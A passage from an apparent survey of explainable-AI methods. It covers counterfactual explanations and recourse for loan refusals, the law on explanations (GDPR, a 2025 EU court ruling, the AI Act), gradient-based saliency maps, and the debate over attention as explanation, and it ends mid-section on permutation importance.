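The first two terms resemble those of Wachter and colleagues, except that yloss is zero once a counterfactual is safely on the right side of the decision. The third term rewards variety. In it, det(K) is the determinant of K, a table of similarities in which the entry for two counterfactuals is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). With two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their similarity, so it is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are one unit apart and close to 1 if they are very different. Users can also fix a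 feature or limit its range.

On four datasets about bail, income and credit, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid, meaning they changed the model's output. However, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that average validity on hospital triage data ranged from 99% down to 68%. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, a review from August 2026, still recommends DiCE as well suited to finance and healthcare.

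Even a varied set of options may not include a usable one. In one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, a model predicted that a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job would earn no more than $50,000. The first suggestion for changing the prediction was to be a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. The other three were to be 34 and self-employed with a doctorate, to be 47 and married with a white-collar job, and to marry, finish professional school and work 57 hours a week. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they included a higher degree without an increase in age. The researchers could filter such cases out afterwards, but only by writing rules about how education and age are related.

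### Finding out whether any way exists

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, began with what a person can do. They call a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering things under their control "recourse". Their program looks for an action a, a list of changes to the features, that solves:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

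A(x) contains only the actions open to this person. Age is fixed, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. Because the problem is an integer program, an optimisation over separate options, a standard solver can either find the easiest action or prove that none exists. The searches above cannot prove this because they may miss an action that does exist. However, the method works only for linear models.

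If the bank counts only recent missed payments, the refused applicant can wait until his no longer count. If they stay on his record forever, he can't act on two of the three answers and has to earn 44 thousand.

Ustun and colleagues found a real case of this in data on 30,000 credit-card customers. They trained a series of models, each pushed harder than the last to use few features. Accuracy barely changed, but although everyone had recourse under the least restricted models, some people had none under the more restricted ones. Among people with recourse, the median person had to move some feature by at least 20 percentiles at first, and by at least 39 as the restriction increased. The cause was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which the researchers suggested replacing with one for recent defaults.

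Another experiment left everyone under 35 out of the training data. Under the resulting model, the median change young adults needed to reverse a decision was 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everybody. An applicant looking only at his own letter could not detect either problem.

### What would have kept the decision the same

A person may also want to know which facts were enough to produce the decision. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, borrowed two ideas from medicine. A doctor diagnoses flu because a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, and also because the patient has no sputum or chills, which would have suggested pneumonia. The first group are pertinent positives, whose presence is just sufficient for the conclusion, and the second are pertinent negatives, whose absence is necessary for it. Their Contrastive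 Explanations Method (CEM) looks for both. It finds pertinent negatives by adding a change δ to the input x₀ and minimising:

c × f_neg + β × |δ|₁ + |δ|₂² + γ × |x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)|₂²

The term f_neg falls as some other class overtakes the original one, and the next two terms keep the change small. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress realistic examples and rebuild them. It rebuilds unrealistic ones badly, so the last term favours realistic inputs. CEM's pertinent negative for a handwritten 3 was a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned it into a 5. Pertinent positives come from a similar search that keeps as little of the input as possible.

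IBM's toolkit paper uses CEM for Bob, its refused applicant. To apply CEM to a loan, someone has to define which values count as "nothing". A black pixel is a natural choice in an image of a digit, but a loan application has no equally obvious one. If "nothing" means zero income and zero missed payments, an empty application scores 0 and the bank already refuses it, so no fact about the applicant is needed for a refusal. If "nothing" means the average applicant's values, the applicant's missed payments alone lower the score to 0.8, which is enough for a refusal, while the applicant's income alone leaves it at 1.2, which is not. This is another form of SHAP's baseline problem.

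Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018, gives a rule meant to keep the prediction the same even if other features change. The rule's precision is the proportion of altered inputs satisfying it that get the same prediction, and its coverage is the proportion of all inputs to which it applies. The user sets a minimum precision, such as 95%, and the program adds conditions one at a time, searching for the rule with the widest coverage that meets this minimum.

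For the refused applicant, one anchor is "income of 30 thousand or less and at least one missed payment". Nobody who fits it can score more than 0.9, so all of them are refused and its precision is 100%. "At least two missed payments" is simpler but fails for people on 44 thousand or more. If 15 applicants in 100 fit the simpler rule and 12 of them are refused, its precision is 80% and its coverage is 15%. The first rule might cover only 10%. Unlike the missed-payments surrogate, Anchors shows where its explanation applies. It is less helpful as advice, because an applicant who no longer fits the rule can still be refused. On 31 thousand with two missed payments, this applicant would score 0.35.

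Dhurandhar and colleagues object that some datasets have no such rules, whereas pertinent positives and negatives almost always exist.

### True, but about very little

Mothilal and colleagues say that counterfactuals are "always truthful" to the model because they report its direct output, while methods such as LIME approximate it. That is right if someone has checked the output. But a counterfactual only shows what the model does with two inputs, and many different models would give the same results for those two. Another bank might ignore missed payments and approve everyone who earns at least 44 thousand, and it could still send the applicant the same sentence about his income. Ustun and colleagues say explicitly that the actions they find do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction.

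For black students, the counterfactuals for the law-school network included a change of race to white, which is good evidence that the prediction depended on race. For white students, they changed only exam scores, even though the network was the same. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected characteristic unchanged cannot show that the characteristic was irrelevant.

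Several counterfactuals reveal more about a model than one does. Mothilal and colleagues tested this with a simple program that predicted the model's output on a new input by copying the output of the nearest example it had, either the original or one of the counterfactuals. On the census data, with four counterfactuals, the program scored 0.44 out of 1 at identifying nearby inputs that the model would put in the wanted class. LIME's formula scored 0.19. A few examples can therefore convey as much as LIME about how the model treats similar inputs, although 0.44 is still a modest score and a person reading the counterfactuals in a letter would probably do worse than the program.

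A bank may not want to give an applicant several counterfactuals, because they can reveal most of the formula it wants to keep secret. If he learns that he would only just have qualified with two missed payments and an income of 44 thousand, or with one and 32 thousand, and he guesses that the formula is linear, he can work out that each missed payment raises the income he needs by 12 thousand. Formal results don't make it easy to choose between giving a few counterfactuals and giving many. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates counterfactuals into necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous. Both are generally intractable to compute.

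### Approvals with no data behind them

A counterfactual can also be true of the model only because of an artifact that the training data don't support. A search for the nearest input that changes the output may end in a region with no training examples. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if an unbroken path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing into another class. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region of its class that contains no such example.

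One study looked for pockets of counterfactuals that were cut off from real data. It sampled many points around each input, out to the nearest correctly classified example of another class, and checked which points it could link to real data by a chain of short steps. Depending on the dataset and model, 29% to 81% of inputs had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby, meaning one with no such link.

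The problem is smaller than those figures suggest. The 81% comes from data on reoffending, where on average 26.6% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. When the researchers ran three existing search methods on the inputs most at risk, 94% to 98% of the results on that dataset were justified. The lowest share on any dataset was 63%, on a small textbook set of iris measurements. A linear model such as the loan formula has no pockets.

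The fault is in the model, and the counterfactual accurately reflects it. This model would approve a loan for an applicant who made the recommended changes, but he has little reason to expect the next model to do the same.

### Advice that people cannot use

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations confuse features with actions. Suppose a lender's model uses income and length of employment, and an applicant learns from a counterfactual that she needs to earn more. If she finds a better-paid job, her length of employment drops to zero and the lender may refuse her again. If she waits for a raise, both features improve and she needs less extra income than the counterfactual specified. She may not even know that the model uses length of employment. In the loan example, an applicant who hears only that he needs a clean payment record could achieve one, move to a job paying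 18 thousand, and fail with a score of 0.9.

The model may also change in the meantime, since lenders regularly retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues suggested that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, which the lender must honour if the applicant makes the changes it describes.

Real loans come with different interest rates, so the lender must also choose which loan the counterfactual leads to, and it could choose the most profitable one. Barocas and colleagues see no fully satisfactory solution. To give advice that suits a person's life, a lender would have to know about her health, family and plans, and collecting that information would damage the autonomy the explanation was meant to protect. Their argument that a counterfactual cannot be both automatic and tailored is persuasive, though a refused applicant may still prefer imperfect advice to none.

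### The law on explanations

Since before modern machine learning, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B have required US lenders that refuse credit to give the specific principal reasons, in practice no more than four. According to Barocas and colleagues, the official guidance suggests two ways to find these reasons, although it is unclear whether lenders use either. One is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. For the loan formula, this is the same calculation as SHAP's with an average baseline, and missed payments come first. If the bank instead sent the applicant the counterfactual about earning 44 thousand, he would have a goal but would not learn which factor counted most against him. Counterfactuals favour features that are easy to change, so they could also hide that a refusal was based largely on race.

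Legal scholars disagreed about whether European law gave people a right to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It explicitly mentions an explanation of the individual decision only in a recital, which is not binding. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation, and that any such right would cover only decisions that were fully automated and had serious effects. They proposed counterfactuals partly as something companies could offer even without a legal duty, and without exposing trade secrets. Other legal scholars read the same articles as creating a right. Barocas and colleagues report that by 2019 the Article 29 Working Party, the official body that interpreted European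 data protection law, had concluded that the GDPR required explanations of specific decisions.

The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

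The Court added that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual, so the ruling gives considerable support to that kind of explanation. But accepting a counterfactual is slightly at odds with requiring an explanation of the principles actually applied, because two banks with different principles can truthfully send the same counterfactual.

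Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right for people seriously affected by a decision. They can ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring, even when the decision is not fully automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

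The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it appears to have kept the original date. It is less clear whether a refused applicant can rely on it yet, because it covers only systems that count as high-risk.

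## Explaining what a neural network used in an image or a text

The loan application has two features, but a small colour photograph has about 150,000, because each of its 224 × 224 pixels has three brightness values. Estimating a Shapley value for each one would take an enormous number of runs. Someone who has the network itself, not just its outputs, can instead calculate how sensitive the output is to each input number. The result is usually a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of an image that a method scores as important to the output. These methods are fast, but they aren't model-agnostic.

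### From a gradient to a saliency map

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer and applies a function to the total, z. The function is often the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps a positive total and turns a negative one into 0.

The gradient of the output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input rises slightly. Training also uses gradients, which a procedure called backpropagation calculates by working backwards through the layers to find how the network's error depends on each weight. With the weights held fixed, the same procedure can find how the score for a class, such as "dog", depends on each pixel.

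Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these gradients into pictures. In a linear model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a particular image I₀ its score S for a class is approximately linear:

S(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The saliency map shows the absolute value of each pixel's entry in w, or the largest of the three absolute values for a colour pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass. Like LIME, the method uses a local linear surrogate, but it shrinks the neighbourhood to a point, so it needs no altered copies of the image and no kernel width.

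Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. They had trained the network only on labels such as "dog", without locations, and the boxes had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on locations. The gradients therefore contain information about where objects are, but an accurate box is weak evidence that a map faithfully explains the network's decision. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water, and boxes drawn from it would do badly in the contest.

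A gradient also measures sensitivity rather than contribution. For the loan formula, the gradients are 0.05 for income and −0.6 for missed payments. They are the same for every applicant, including one who has never missed a payment.

### Adding up gradients along a path

The difference matters most when a unit saturates, meaning that further increases in its input no longer change its output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this with a network that has a single input:

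f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a saliency map would mark the input as irrelevant, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Something similar can happen with a photograph that contains more than enough evidence of a dog. Changing the ears slightly doesn't affect the score, so the ears look unimportant.

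Their solution, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ and adds up the gradients on the straight line between them:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

Here F is the network, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the one-input network with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is this average multiplied by the distance of 2 between baseline and input, which gives 1, the whole output.

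This result illustrates completeness, the property that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). It is the equivalent of SHAP's local accuracy. A program can only approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at a number of points, and the user can check whether it used enough points by comparing the total with F(x) − F(x′). With five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), two are on the slope, so the attribution is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1, which shows that five points are too few. With 25 points, it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

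On the loan formula, with the average applicant as the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives −0.5 for income and −0.9 for missed payments, the same as SHAP. The two methods can disagree when features interact. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input half, as they did for the model that needs both inputs to be 1. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

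They did prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. Shapley values average over many paths, so the theorem does not exclude them. Sarpong and Commey note that later work has shown that several other sets of conditions also single out the straight line. They think this strengthens the case for it, but point out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

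### The baseline for a picture

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and that the network scores near 0. A score near 0 alone isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was 0. With that photograph as the baseline, an attribution for an elephant photograph would partly describe the microscope. For images they use a black picture. For text they replace the numbers representing each word with zeros, which doesn't correspond to any possible text but works because training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

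With a black baseline, black pixels get no attribution. If a network recognises a black umbrella against a bright sky, every umbrella pixel has xᵢ − xᵢ′ = 0, so its attribution is exactly 0, however heavily the network relied on it, and all the attribution goes to the other pixels. With a white baseline, the umbrella can get attribution but a pure white cloud cannot. As with SHAP, a viewer needs to know which baseline the map used. Random noise could also serve as a baseline because it lacks signal, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Cleaner edges make the map more plausible but don't show that it is faithful to the network.

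The best evidence for Integrated Gradients comes from a fault it exposed. In a network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a target such as a protein, several atoms in one molecule got identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers looked at the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. The network did treat those atoms alike, so in this case an independent check confirmed the explanation. In another network, which sorted questions by the kind of answer they needed, the method showed that the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question.

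### Five other ways to trace an output backwards

Free packages such as Captum and iNNvestigate let users choose from a whole family of related methods.

**Gradient × input** multiplies each input by its gradient. On the loan formula it gives 1.5 for income and −1.2 for missed payments, which add up to the score of 0.3. It suits a user who wants to see quickly which inputs raised the score and which lowered it, especially if the model is close to linear. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a possible remedy for saturation, but it doesn't help with the one-input network, where it gives 2 × 0 = 0. Like Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, it always assigns zero to black pixels.

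**SmoothGrad** is for a map that is too speckled to read. It adds random noise gᵢ to the image N times, makes a map E for each copy, and averages them:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) × Σ E(x + gᵢ)

The result can depend on how much noise the user chooses to add. In the one-input network, noise with a standard deviation of 1 pushes about 16% of the copies below x = 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is about 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is practically 0. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) points out that SmoothGrad's inventors judged it by eye because they had no correct map to compare it with.

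**Guided Backpropagation** sends the gradient backwards but replaces negative values with 0 at each ReLU. The maps are sharp, so a user might choose it to see details such as whiskers or stripes. It is bad at explaining why a network chose one class over another. When Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog in *Grad-CAM* (2016), the maps for the two classes were nearly identical. Adebayo and colleagues also found that its maps hardly changed when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, so it is a poor guide to what a network has learned.

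**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in the same paper, does distinguish between classes. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers contain feature maps, grids that record how strongly a pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM usually takes the last convolutional layer, where the patterns may be parts of objects, and calculates:

αₖ = average over the grid of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

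map(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the score for a class, Aₖ is the k-th feature map, and αₖ is that map's weight for the class. Suppose one feature map responds to stripes and another to floppy ears, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 for "tiger cat". A cell with stripes at strength 2 gets 1.0, and a cell with ears at strength 2 gets −0.6, which the formula turns into 0. The weights would be different for "boxer", and the map could highlight the ears instead.

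Grad-CAM is a sensible choice for finding the region behind one class when a picture contains several objects, but its map is coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 × 14, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. The map can show that a cat mattered, but not whether its stripes did. To recover the detail, they multiplied the map by the one from Guided Backpropagation, but Adebayo and colleagues found that the combination was just as insensitive to random weights as Guided Backpropagation alone.

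Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM located objects, so Chaszczewicz is a little unfair in writing that nobody had evaluated these early methods quantitatively. Grad-CAM's error rate on the network's top prediction was 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for maps like Simonyan and colleagues'. But this test has the same weakness as the 2013 contest. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf, which is outside any box around the butterfly but may well have been used by the network.

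**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. In its basic form, each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they sent:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ] × Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the share that unit j received, and zᵢⱼ is the output of unit i multiplied by the weight of its connection to j. If a unit with a share of 0.9 has weighted inputs of 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 0.6 back to the first and 0.3 to the second. A common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to 0. LRP suits a user who wants to divide the output score into positive and negative shares for each pixel in one backward pass.

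Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function. For non-negative inputs, their two networks compute max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂). Both output 1 when x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1. In the first network, the final unit receives 3 and −1 from the inputs, so LRP gives them credits of 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, 1 is subtracted from x₁ earlier, so the final unit receives 2 and −1, and the credits are 2 and −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Deep SHAP has the same fault as LRP. The fault is serious if the aim is to explain the function, but someone studying how a particular network reached its answer might want the explanation to depend on the network's structure.

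LRP may also not be worth the extra effort for some networks. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, with a baseline of zero, ε-LRP is equivalent to gradient × input in a ReLU network without constant terms.

### Attention weights in a text

Gradient methods work on text too, but many text networks came with what looked like a ready-made explanation. In such a network, an encoder reads the text and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state hᵢ a score eᵢ, converts the scores to weights that add up to 1, and passes on the weighted average:

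αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

h = Σ αᵢ hᵢ

Researchers often coloured words by their attention weights and presented the result as the reason for the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned in 2017 that this explanation was incomplete, because words can also influence the output through the encoder.

Whether the weights affect a network's score can depend on its encoder. Suppose a network rates the review "what a waste" and gives the three words weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the encoder keeps the words separate, their hidden states might have values of 0, 0 and −5, for a score of −4. Moving the weight of 0.8 from "waste" to "what" would change the score to −0.5, so the weights do determine the result. But an encoder that reads the whole text may spread the negative sentiment to every hidden state. If each has a value of −4, the score is −4 whatever the weights are. The coloured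 text would highlight "waste" with either encoder.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention explains a model's predictions in text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions. They reasoned that if attention explained predictions, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

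The first test compared attention with gradients and with the change in the output when a word was left out. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for leaving words out. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was only 0.08 to 0.13 for gradients, depending on the class. A much simpler encoder that did not mix the words reached about 0.65 on both datasets, which supports the idea that mixing causes the low agreement.

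They then changed the weights of trained networks while keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative review, the network gave "waste" a large weight, but shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by just 0.006. The researchers also searched for the most different weights that left the prediction almost the same, and found a set that emphasised "was" instead. They found such alternatives for a great many texts. Hospital records that the network classed as diabetic were an exception, probably because a few words were enough to determine the classification.

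Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as ground truth. They accepted that the rankings of many irrelevant words could lower τ, and that the network's own attention layer might never have produced the substitute weights.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested whether attention weights identified the hidden states that mattered to the final decision, which is easier than identifying the original words that mattered. They set chosen weights to 0, rescaled the rest, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The state with the highest weight usually had more effect than a random one, but setting its weight to 0 left the decision unchanged in the vast majority of cases.

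They also removed states one by one until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the states with the highest weights first should change the decision quickly. This order changed it sooner than a random order, but ranking the states by gradient often changed it sooner still. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This test is stronger evidence than the correlations because it measures the effect on the decision and does not assume that another method is right. However, it covers only text classification and the last attention layer.

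In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found Jain and Wallace's correlations convincing but rejected their argument based on substitute attention weights. A trained network calculates its attention weights with parameters that were trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

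"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the networks needed attention by giving every word equal weight. It measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. On two news datasets, F1 hardly fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, so the paper excluded them from later tests. On diabetes records, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper also trained eight networks from different random starting points. For records without diabetes, the attention weights varied a lot between these networks, which makes the substitute attention weights look less remarkable.

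Next they trained a whole adversarial network to match the original's predictions while using weights as different as possible. The network succeeded, although its weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. Finally they tested whether the weights helped a simple model that processes each word separately. The table gives that model's F1 with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
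|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights are clearly not arbitrary. The adversarial weights were much worse on every dataset except anaemia. The diabetes comparison is a little unfair, because the adversarial network for that dataset had an F1 of only 0.690. For full film reviews, however, the adversarial network's F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's. Two networks can therefore predict equally well even if only one has attention weights that help another model, and a network's accuracy does not show which kind it is.

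Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that ordinary training tends to put attention on informative words. This does not show that those words caused the network's decision, because weights that help a different model need not describe the original one. They acknowledged this, writing that their own adversarial results should give pause to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. Their reply also does not refute Serrano and Smith's finding, because that finding does not depend on substitute weights. Attention is a reasonable way to guess which words mattered, but someone who has to justify a decision should test those guesses by removing the words.

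### From BiLSTMs to transformers

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out that the dispute had mostly concerned BiLSTMs with a single attention mechanism. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, apply attention many times. DistilBERT, a small transformer, has 6 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it produces 72 sets of weights for one text. A user who wants to colour the words has to choose a set or combine them. Later layers also weight hidden states that earlier layers have already mixed, the same problem as with a BiLSTM's encoder. The paper questioned using attention as an explanation when saliency methods were available, and cited work from 2020 on training networks to produce deceptive attention weights.

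Saliency methods did not settle the question either. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) compared explanations of DistilBERT's predictions and found that almost no methods, attention-based or not, correlated strongly with one another. This weakens Jain and Wallace's first test, because a low correlation with gradients counts against attention only if gradients come close to showing what the model used. Chaszczewicz makes the same objection to judging explanations by whether they agree.

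Researchers also tried to correct attention weights. *Order in the Court* (2021) describes one correction that accounts for the size of the numbers each weight multiplies. The size matters because a weight of 0.8 on a hidden state close to zero contributes very little.

Large language models also complicate attribution because they write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues had already faced this problem in translation, where they calculated a separate attribution for every output token. When "good morning ladies and gentlemen" was translated into German, "Morgen" was attributed mostly to "morning", which is easy to check. Explaining a long answer this way would produce hundreds of separate maps, none of which would cover the answer as a whole.

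Attention was still used as an explanation in late 2025. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which statutes apply to a court case and uses the model's attention weights over the sentences as the explanation. It cites Jain and Wallace's criticism but adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's view that attention provides at least partial transparency. It tests the explanations by removing the highest-weighted sentences and checking how the predictions change. This is better than relying on colour highlighting alone, but a lawyer would also need to know whether removing other sentences changes the prediction just as much.

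## Inspecting a whole model and its internal parts

An executive could read explanations of a thousand decisions by a bank's model and still not know whether it generally relies on sensible factors. Kim and Doshi-Velez warn that explanations of specific predictions may not let even an expert understand how a system works as a whole. Global methods try to provide that understanding. Some summarise a model's outputs across a dataset and are model-agnostic. Others examine the numbers inside a neural network, so they require access to it.

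### Averages that hide what a feature does

A partial dependence plot, which Friedman proposed in 2001, shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature changes. For feature j and a value v, the height of the curve is:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v)

The sum runs over the N people in the data. To plot missed payments in the loan formula, an analyst sets every applicant's missed payments to 0 and averages the scores, then repeats this with 1, 2 and so on. The average income is 40 thousand, so the curve passes through 2.0, 1.4 and 0.8 at 0, 1 and 2 missed payments. The executive can see from the curve that each missed payment lowers the score by 0.6 points, exactly as it does in the formula.

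For other models, the average can hide a feature's effect completely. This happens to x₁ when a model computes f = x₁ × x₂ and x₂ is equally often +1 and −1.

| x₁ | Output when x₂ = +1 | Output when x₂ = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Changing x₁ changes every output, but its partial dependence is a flat line at 0 because its effects on the two halves of the data cancel out. This makes x₁ look irrelevant.

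Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which draw a separate line for each row of the data. Here, half the lines would rise with a slope of 1 and half would fall with a slope of −1. The partial dependence curve is the average of the ICE lines. If the lines aren't parallel, the feature's effect depends on other features. The lines for the loan formula are parallel, so the feature has the same effect on everyone.

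Goldstein and colleagues also applied ICE to a model of median house prices in Boston neighbourhoods. On average, the predicted price fell slightly as homes got older. When they shifted the neighbourhoods' lines to start from the same point, the lines spread apart by up to about 14% of the range of prices. The predicted price tended to rise with age in neighbourhoods with more rooms per home than the median, and to fall in the others. Looking only at the average would have hidden these opposite trends and suggested that age hardly mattered.

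An ICE line records the model's outputs exactly, but it can still mislead because much of the line may describe people or houses that could not exist.

### Shuffling one feature

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that each person gets somebody else's value for that feature, and runs the model again without retraining it. The importance is the increase in error:

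VIⱼ = Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

L is the error of a prediction against the true answer yᵢ. Suppose x₁ is also equally often +1 and −1, and the true answer is always x₁ × x₂. Shuffling x₁ reverses the sign of about half the outputs. Each reversed output is off by 2, so its squared error is 4, and the average squared error rises from 0 to about 2. Permutation importance therefore detects the feature that partial dependence missed, but it doesn't show whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the output.

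A feature's importance to a model can differ from its importance to one decision. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the average importance of a feature is twice its squared weight times its variance. Suppose the bank fitted its formula this way, and the standard deviation is 20 thousand for income and 1 for missed payments. Income has an importance of 2 × 0.05² × 20² = 2, and missed payments have an importance of 2 × 0.6² × 1² = 0.72. Income matters more to the model as a whole, although missed payments took more points off the refused applicant's score.

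Permutation importance also describes only one model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, pointed out that a feature one accurate model relies on may be unimportant to another. They proposed calculating the range of a feature's importance across all accurate models of a chosen type. They applied this to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to study how much models that predict reoffending rely on race and sex. The range can give outsiders some idea of what a secret model relies on, if that model is accurate and of the type studied.

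### Why correlated features cause trouble

Shuffling can create impossible inputs, as can the marginal version of SHAP. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that shuffling can make a model predict outcomes for pregnant men.

To see how much this matters, they simulated data from a formula they knew:

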